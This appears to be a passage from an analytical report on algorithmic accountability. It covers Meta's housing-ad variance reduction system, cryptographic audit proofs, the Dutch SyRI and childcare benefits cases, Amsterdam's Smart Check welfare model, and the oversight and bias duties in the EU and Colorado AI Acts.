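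The settlement also counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions divide equally. Upturn (2025), an advocacy group whose staff helped write the 2019 study, makes the same objection. In the paired tests of Imana and colleagues, VRS reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement, so the audience became more equal while nobody gained. (The two versions ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so different competition may explain some of this.)

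When Imana and colleagues split the same budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than VRS did. Few advertisers know their customers' race, and a landlord who runs separate campaigns by race might be sued. The comparison still suggests that Meta's design caused the loss of reach, rather than the aim of balancing the audience.

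Coverage also has a loophole, because an advertisement with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements, assuming that housing advertisements are similar in size. A company allowed to leave 19 per cent of advertisements above the threshold could choose the largest ones, which account for 79 per cent of all impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this. A regulator could close the loophole by setting separate targets for large and small campaigns.

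The settlement covers only housing, and only sex and race, though the Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children. Meta extended VRS to American job and credit advertisements in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), but it had agreed no targets for these. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was 55 to 60 per cent Black, much nearer to the result without VRS than to the result under the housing label. They tested only one advertisement, three times, but the pattern is what one would expect if Meta tuned the system to the targets it had to meet. Job advertisements got a weaker version of VRS, although they had wider gaps than housing advertisements in the 2019 study.

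### The end of the term

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the agreement would run until 27 June 2026. Meta must operate VRS and report on it only while the agreement lasts, so unless the parties extended it, Meta has been free since that date to weaken the system or switch it off. The department could not revive its old case, because when VRS launched it gave up its claims about Meta's earlier conduct. It would need evidence of new violations, and without compliance reports, that evidence would have to come from experiments like those of Ali and Imana.

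### Checking a figure without seeing the system

Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic but not the records behind it, which Meta had privacy and trade secrecy reasons not to hand over. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article, proposes using cryptography to check more while disclosing less. With it, an organisation could prove that it had applied the same rule to everybody without publishing the rule.

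They relied partly on cryptographic commitments. A company runs its file and a secret random number through a function that produces a short string of characters, then publishes the string. Nobody can recover the file from the string. If the company later changes even one entry, the file no longer matches the string, so the company cannot swap in a better-looking model or dataset undetected after a complaint.

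A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about the sealed file without opening it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe the usual method. The company rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C, and proves that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

where x is the public input and y the public result. For Meta, w could be the record of every impression, x the published string together with the agreed thresholds, and y a coverage of 85.5 per cent. The proof could include the estimation of race, so that no auditor would see anyone's surname.

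To keep the check short, the company encodes all the steps in one long polynomial, commits to it, and reveals its value at a few random points. A false step produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and there are a billion billion points to choose from, a false step has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing the check at a single random point.

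Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework that fits such proofs into the ordinary process of developing and running a model, and they recommend full proofs for audits on demand. Proving every output of a busy system takes too much computation, so some of the methods they review prove only a random sample. If a company cheats on 1 per cent of outputs and the auditor samples 500, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. If it cheats on one output in 10,000, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Another system they describe calculates fairness metrics from encrypted entries on a public board.

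Scaramuzza and colleagues present the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company complies with the law. A proof that coverage was 85.5 per cent would not establish that the sealed record contained every impression, that BISG had assigned people the right race, or that the eligible audience was a fair baseline. An auditor could partly check whether the record is complete by buying test advertisements. The auditor would know roughly how many people saw them and where, and could require Meta to prove that the sealed record agrees.

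A proof also cannot make unrepresentative data representative. The New York auditor who generated applicants' scores with a random number function could have attached a valid proof to every impact ratio.

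## Dutch welfare fraud detection: from court defeat to Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The Dutch government refused to disclose how it searched for welfare fraud, although it had no trade secret to protect. It argued that people who knew the method would change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 a court struck down the law that authorised the search, largely because of this secrecy. By then a scandal over childcare benefits had broken, and the city of Amsterdam had begun work on a model it wanted to be open and fair.

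### SyRI: a law that nobody could check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let Dutch public bodies link their files on people and look for signs of benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, housing and health insurance. A processing agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and awarded points for each risk indicator that applied, with more points for rarer indicators. It restored the name of anyone whose total passed a cutoff, and government analysts then decided whom to report as worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

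One possible indicator of fraud was claiming welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as half of a couple. The government gave a few such examples but withheld the actual indicators, even from the judges. It assured them that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the District Court of The Hague said it could not assess this claim because the government had given it no objectively verifiable information.

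The challengers, a group of civil rights organisations and a trade union, relied mainly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may interfere with that right only for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to it. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that SyRI was a suitable tool for it. To judge proportionality, the court needed to know what the system did, but the law did not specify which facts indicated a risk, how the model combined them or how anyone had validated it. The court doubted that people could defend themselves against a report without knowing these things. It also saw a risk, which no outsider could rule out, that SyRI would link fraud to low income or a migrant background. The government had used SyRI only in districts it considered problem areas. No independent body reviewed a project before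 it began.

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding. The government had to justify the interference but had withheld the evidence it needed to do so, so secrecy hurt the government in this case, whereas in *Loomis* it had hurt the defendant. The court did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated, and it refused to order the government to publish the risk models, saying a separate administrative procedure was available for that. It also left open whether a future law could keep a model secret if other safeguards compensated for the secrecy.

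### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, checks their entitlement later and reclaims any overpayment. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators to estimate the risk of an error in an application. Staff checked the riskiest applications by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being non-Dutch, combined with other indicators, made a check more likely, according to the *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In that decision, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

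The fine covered three violations. The benefits office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, had used nationality in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and had used it in searches for organised fraud. The authority called the second and third practices discriminatory because the office had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality. In April 2022, the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (news agency AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

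Press coverage sometimes treated the first two violations as one. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the system still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of an allowance. But the model classified a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. Officials did look up second nationalities when they investigated organised fraud.

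The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, needed nearly two years to get accurate answers. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The regulator's investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, recounts that the head of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete. The same month, investigators questioned staff and examined the systems on site.

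The model selected people for checks, but officials and the rules they applied determined what happened next. Some parents had to repay thousands of euros. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee found that the office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. In 2014 the office stopped payments to hundreds of families before asking them for proof, and only 27 of the stops were justified, according to the tax publication Nextens.

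Officials could also discriminate without a model. In two cases, officials requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality because they suspected fraud, according to a government response published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government denied that caseworkers had selected people by second nationality, though caseworkers could see it on their screens.

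Nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud over six years, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Nobody can divide the harm neatly between the model and the people who used it, but removing nationality from the model would only have changed which parents were checked. Parents whom the model selected for a fair reason could still have lost their allowance before anyone asked them for receipts.

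### Amsterdam's model and its inputs

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications. In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted investigators to bother fewer people and find more real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back.

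Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project together. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center, follows the people involved. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical companion from Lighthouse Reports, analyses the model. The city handed over code and documents at once, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Because privacy law protected the applicants' records, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

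Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values, like a scorecard with points learned from data. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, went to investigators.

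Such a model meets Rudin's demand, made in the debate about COMPAS, for an interpretable formula. An official can see how many points an applicant got for having had four addresses. But the curve does not show whether migrants move house more often than other people, or whether earlier caseworkers had been too suspicious of people who moved often. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the mistakes made in them. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

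### Which errors to equalise

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness metrics for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

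The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the same results support a complaint from either group. The city chose to equalise the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the measure in the last row focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

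This choice is reasonable, but a model can meet the target and still be more likely to flag a correct application from one group than from the other. The table implies that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had lowered the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7 per cent, it would have met its target exactly. Yet the model would still have flagged 34 per cent (13.7/40.3) of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. Someone with a correct application would probably care more about that difference than about the shares of all applicants.

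### What the welfare recipients' council could change

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After three meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It considered age a discriminatory risk factor and thought the use of personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

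The city dropped age and some other inputs but continued with the project. According to a project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did improve the design, but the Participation Council cared most about whether the system should be built at all, and the city rejected its non-binding advice on that question. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

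### Reweighting the training data

In 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications, and experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

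To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with Western nationalities, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 60 did. A standard method gives each case a weight that makes the two groups look alike:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
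| Did not | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted records, nationality no longer predicts the outcome, so training is less likely to favour inputs that act as proxies for it. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. After the reweighting, the two groups' false positive shares were almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

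The city did not try to correct other biases. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the earlier table. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a poor model can sometimes improve on several definitions of fairness at once. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts, and that the city would struggle to detect it.

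### The live pilot

From spring to summer 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at picking out the applications that warranted investigation.

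The city's project history is more favourable, stating that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the joint article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's technical analysis, the model completely replaced the first screening, which would rule out a direct comparison. If the technical analysis is right, any claim about whether the model beat caseworkers in the pilot depends on figures from different applicants.

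The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Suppose the true figure was 50 per cent in the training data and 7 per cent among new applicants, and that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data. For a new applicant at the cutoff of 0.56, the odds of needing an investigation would be

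(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9 per cent. The city could have raised the cutoff to fix this, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The correction may have been too large for the new applicants. If reweighting lowers one group's rate of false flags by 4 percentage points, but the gap among later applicants would have been only 1 point without it, the other group's rate ends up 3 points higher. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it does not easily explain the reversal by sex, because the city had not corrected for sex. The pilot's applicants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that changed how the inputs related to errors.

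Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and 15 per cent of the men were wrongly flagged. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would be 18.3 per cent, a gap of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6. On those assumptions, the pilot was too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently. That mattered because the city had decided to continue only if it could rule out discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that it could not. His team wanted about another twelve months to test and refine the model.

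In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### Three readings of the failure

Amsterdam tested its model before and during use, found a problem and stopped, and it can cite this as evidence that its safeguards worked. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Amsterdam itself set the fairness target and decided what to do when the model missed it. The outcome depended on an alderman who expected criticism if he continued the pilot. The pilot also caused harm, because the people it flagged faced real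 investigations.

De Zwart thinks the aim was wrong from the start. In his view, a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and better weights cannot change that. He suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it. Such a model could also be biased and overlook some groups, but a mistake would do much less harm if it led to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit. The childcare scandal supports this argument, since much of the harm there came from the severity of the consequences.

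Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that by stopping it the city also chose to rely on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. The city had good reason not to switch to a model that brought no clear improvement, but much less reason to leave the caseworkers' screening as it was. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised that caseworkers were biased, because the council had always said that the existing system discriminated.

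### The algorithm register

The Dutch government runs a public register in which public bodies describe their algorithms in a standard format. An entry can cover the system's purpose, data, risks and human involvement, as well as any impact assessments, which EU law now requires for some systems. This gives residents far more information than the law behind SyRI did. It also lets researchers find systems they didn't know existed.

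Smart Check's entry shows how such a description can mislead. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the automatic English translation, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the algorithm as out of use. It still includes claims, written before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and assesses applications better than staff do. It gives neither the pilot's results nor the city's reason for stopping, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective system.

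Other entries have gaps. Amsterdam lists a face-comparison tool, meant to prevent people from registering with a lookalike's identity, as "impactful" and in use, but leaves the impact assessment field blank. The city may not have done an assessment, or may have failed to record one. In spring 2026, public bodies were still updating the register, and its format still allowed important fields to be left empty for impactful algorithms. These examples don't show how complete the register is as a whole. Measuring that would require a separate list of the algorithms public bodies use, for instance from their purchasing records, to identify systems missing from the register.

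## The EU and Colorado AI Acts: general duties for high-risk systems

In the Dutch cases, judges and officials had to work out what openness or fairness required after the systems had been built. A general statute can set the requirements beforehand. The EU's AI Act and a Colorado act, both passed in 2024, impose duties on whoever builds or uses a "high-risk" system, whether or not it has harmed anyone. No system has yet had to meet either set of duties, because the EU has postponed its own until December 2027 and Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

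### What the EU act requires

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the act's Annex III or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Annex III also covers welfare benefits, policing and the courts, so tools like COMPAS, Smart Check and Workday's would generally fall under it. It includes targeted job advertisements but not housing advertisements.

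The developer, which the act calls the provider, has most of the duties:

| Article | Duty | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | "sufficiently representative", "appropriate measures" |
| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
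| 13 | Give deployers usable instructions | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Let people supervise and stop the system | "effectively overseen" |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | An "appropriate level" of each |
| 27 | Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights | No level of risk rules out using the system |
| 86 | Deployers must explain decisions to the people affected | "clear and meaningful" |

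The EU AI Act has four of the five parts of an enforceable requirement. It names who owes each duty, requires records, gives national market surveillance authorities the power to inspect them, and sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the high-risk duties. It lacks a testable standard. Article 15 sets no minimum level of accuracy, so an inspector can check whether a log exists but not whether a hiring model that is right 80 per cent of the time is accurate enough.

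Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers, not towards the people they assess. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. They must report its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge when that is. A bank could therefore receive a single overall accuracy figure without learning how the errors are split between men and women.

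A developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but logs of the system's activity need to be kept for only six months unless another law requires longer. Disputes can last much longer than that. More than five years after winning her first decision, CK was still trying to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had scored her.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a system could affect people before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be harmed and how, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the result to the authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool. The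 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This saves work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about whether a system treats groups equally.

### Developers that assess themselves

New York makes employers hire an outside auditor, but the EU lets most developers of Annex III systems check their own work. The developer compares its system with the requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and puts the CE mark on it. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. An authority can later examine the documents and, in some cases, the source code.

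A developer may also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it serves a listed purpose, if the system does only a minor task such as sorting files. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The developer must record its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. New York's law has no comparable requirement, so nobody can tell exempt tools from unlawful ones. The original EU act also required the developer to enter a short summary of its grounds in the database, but the 2026 amendments removed that requirement. Outsiders will see which condition the developer relies on, but only authorities can ask why it applies.

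Harmonised standards are meant to make the open wording testable. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, and publishes a reference to each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a standard with a published reference is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A developer may choose another method, but must itself show that the method is good enough.

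### Bias in data, from the article to the engineer

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The article doesn't define bias or specify a metric for it.

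*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines two draft standards, one on data and one on bias, as they stood in June 2025. Davenport leads the working group writing them. The data standard covers how a developer plans, labels, releases and maintains a dataset, and refers to the bias standard for removing bias. The bias standard has sections on a process for assessing bias in datasets, measures of bias, and reducing bias in the raw data and labels. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside "measures of bias".

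Suppose an engineer is building a tool to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, and has 10,000 past applications that recruiters labelled suitable or unsuitable. She would first compare the applicants in the data with the people the tool will assess. If an ethnic minority made up 10 per cent of past applicants but will make up 20 per cent of future ones, she might collect more records or give the existing ones more weight. She would then compare the labels:

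| Labelled suitable | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| With a forklift licence | 2,250 of 4,500 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| Without a licence | 450 of 4,500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| All applicants | 2,700 of 9,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it disappears when we compare applicants with the same licence status. Whether it counts as bias depends on the job. If new staff must drive a forklift on their first day, the employer has a good reason to ask for a licence. If the employer trains everyone in a week, asking for one puts minority applicants at a disadvantage for very little benefit.

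Better statistics do not settle this. Ferrara describes a test of whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for relevant facts about the applicants. A model that relied on the licence in this example would pass. Ferrara also proposes training a second program to predict each applicant's group from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. Its predictions here would be better than chance, because fewer minority applicants get credit for a licence, so the same model would fail. Prescribing either test in a standard would therefore mean choosing one idea of equal treatment over another.

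The table also relies on the recruiters' labels being accurate. If the recruiters had underrated minority applicants, whether or not they had licences, the model would learn to do the same. To check for this, the engineer could ask new assessors to relabel a sample of the applications with the names removed.

To do all this, she needs data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR restricts. The AI Act's new Article 4a permits its use where bias checks strictly require it and no other data, such as synthetic data, would do. The permission already applies, but the duty to check does not yet. To protect applicants, the developer may not give other parties access to the data and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. This makes the check harder to verify, because an outside auditor would probably have to rely on the developer's own results. The original act contained a similar permission, which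 Davenport's group had left out of its draft, partly because the group did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### Who chooses the measure

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that this arrangement would leave the most important decisions to private standards bodies. Companies can pay staff to attend years of technical meetings, while few civil rights groups can. Nobody elects the members, and the public has usually had to buy the standards to read them. (In 2024 the CJEU annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose four standards, three of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.)

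Defenders reply that a parliament could not write tests for every kind of AI or revise them as methods change. The Commission also decides which standards to request and whether to accept them, and it can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. Davenport's appeal for papers and new members suggests that the shortage of outside views is not deliberate, though people can respond only if they have the time.

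A standard can avoid value choices by requiring only that developers pick a measure of bias, justify it, apply it and record the result. But the developer then makes the value choices, and it is even less accountable than a committee and also assesses its own compliance. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed that standards at least require developers to disclose such choices and the test results, so that the people affected can argue about them. This seems the best use of a standard where no measure is clearly right. The warehouse tool's developer would publish both the 10-point gap and its reason for treating the licence as relevant, and an employer that trains its own drivers could see that the reason did not apply to it.

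### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in the same package that would amend the GDPR. The AI part has since become law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

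The regulation gives late standards and late national authorities as its two main reasons. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments were published, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a contact point to the Commission, and three more countries had yet to complete their designation. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them.

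Without standards, developers would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant while risking a large fine, so there was a case for delaying the duties. The duties themselves have hardly changed. But the standards may be late again, and the new dates apply whether or not they are ready. The dates also matter because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendments make clear that this exemption covers every later copy of the same model.

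A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling it indefinitely without meeting any of the requirements, while a company that launches an equivalent tool in January 2028 must meet all of them. The exemption also discourages the first company from redesigning a model that turns out to be biased, because a significant change would make the duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

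### Explanations from the deployer

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". The article entered the act with little discussion, according to the research programme AlgoSoc.

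Article 86 covers cases that the GDPR may miss, because the decision does not have to be automated. If a loan officer weighs a credit score against an applicant's bank statements, the score may not be an automated decision even after the *SCHUFA* ruling, but Article 86 can still apply. Where the GDPR already provides the same right, people have to use the GDPR instead.

Article 86 is weak because it places the duty to explain on the deployer alone. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU worried that a bank generally does not know how an agency calculated a credit score. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A bank could cover the main elements of its decision by saying that it considered the applicant's income and a score that was too low, but this would be of little help to someone who thinks the score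 is wrong. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The CJEU interpreted the GDPR this way and could well interpret Article 86 the same way.

It may be impossible to test the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The article is outside the postponed chapter and has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The exemption for older systems appears to cover deployers as well as developers, so if a bank keeps using a 2027 model unchanged, the people it assesses could go without the right for years.

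### Whether people can supervise a model

Human oversight is meant to catch problems that the other duties fail to prevent. Under Article 14 of the EU Act, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors.

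Supervisors can also make results worse. Let e be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, h the share of its wrong outputs that a supervisor corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she mistakenly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. A supervisor who corrects 30 per cent of those errors but overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct results removes 30 errors and adds 45. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 30 of the 900 correct results, or about 3.3 per cent.

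In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. In an earlier experiment, Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Those who saw a risk tool's prediction still did worse than the tool alone, and they could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own. The tool also led them to raise their estimates of risk for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

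Those participants were amateurs, but professionals did not do much better in a later study at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. When Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

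Other evidence supports oversight. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the risk tool show some wrong scores. The call workers followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI helped when the people were better at the task than the AI. Oversight therefore seems to work best when the supervisor has information that isn't in the model's input, and worst when she sees only that input and the score.

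Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 70 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 49 per cent of false matches will get past both. If they make the same mistakes because both trust the software, close to 70 per cent will. National or EU law can waive the second check for police and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

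A standard could make Article 14 testable by having deployers slip known errors into a supervisor's work and record how many she catches and how many correct results she overturns. Green would forbid public bodies to use a system until they have evidence that the planned oversight works. The 2026 amendments weakened the training duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, only to support the development of that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent and trained supervisors.

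### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 act aimed at discrimination more directly than the EU's. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact as well as unequal treatment. Courts have long applied reasonable care to drivers and doctors, so Colorado left courts to develop the standard case by case, whereas the EU relies on engineers to write its standards in advance.

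The Colorado act presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it completed certain steps, so companies did not have to wait for the courts to define the term. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, publish a summary of the systems it used, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it found that a system had caused discrimination. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, but would have had to show that the company had failed to use reasonable care despite completing these steps.

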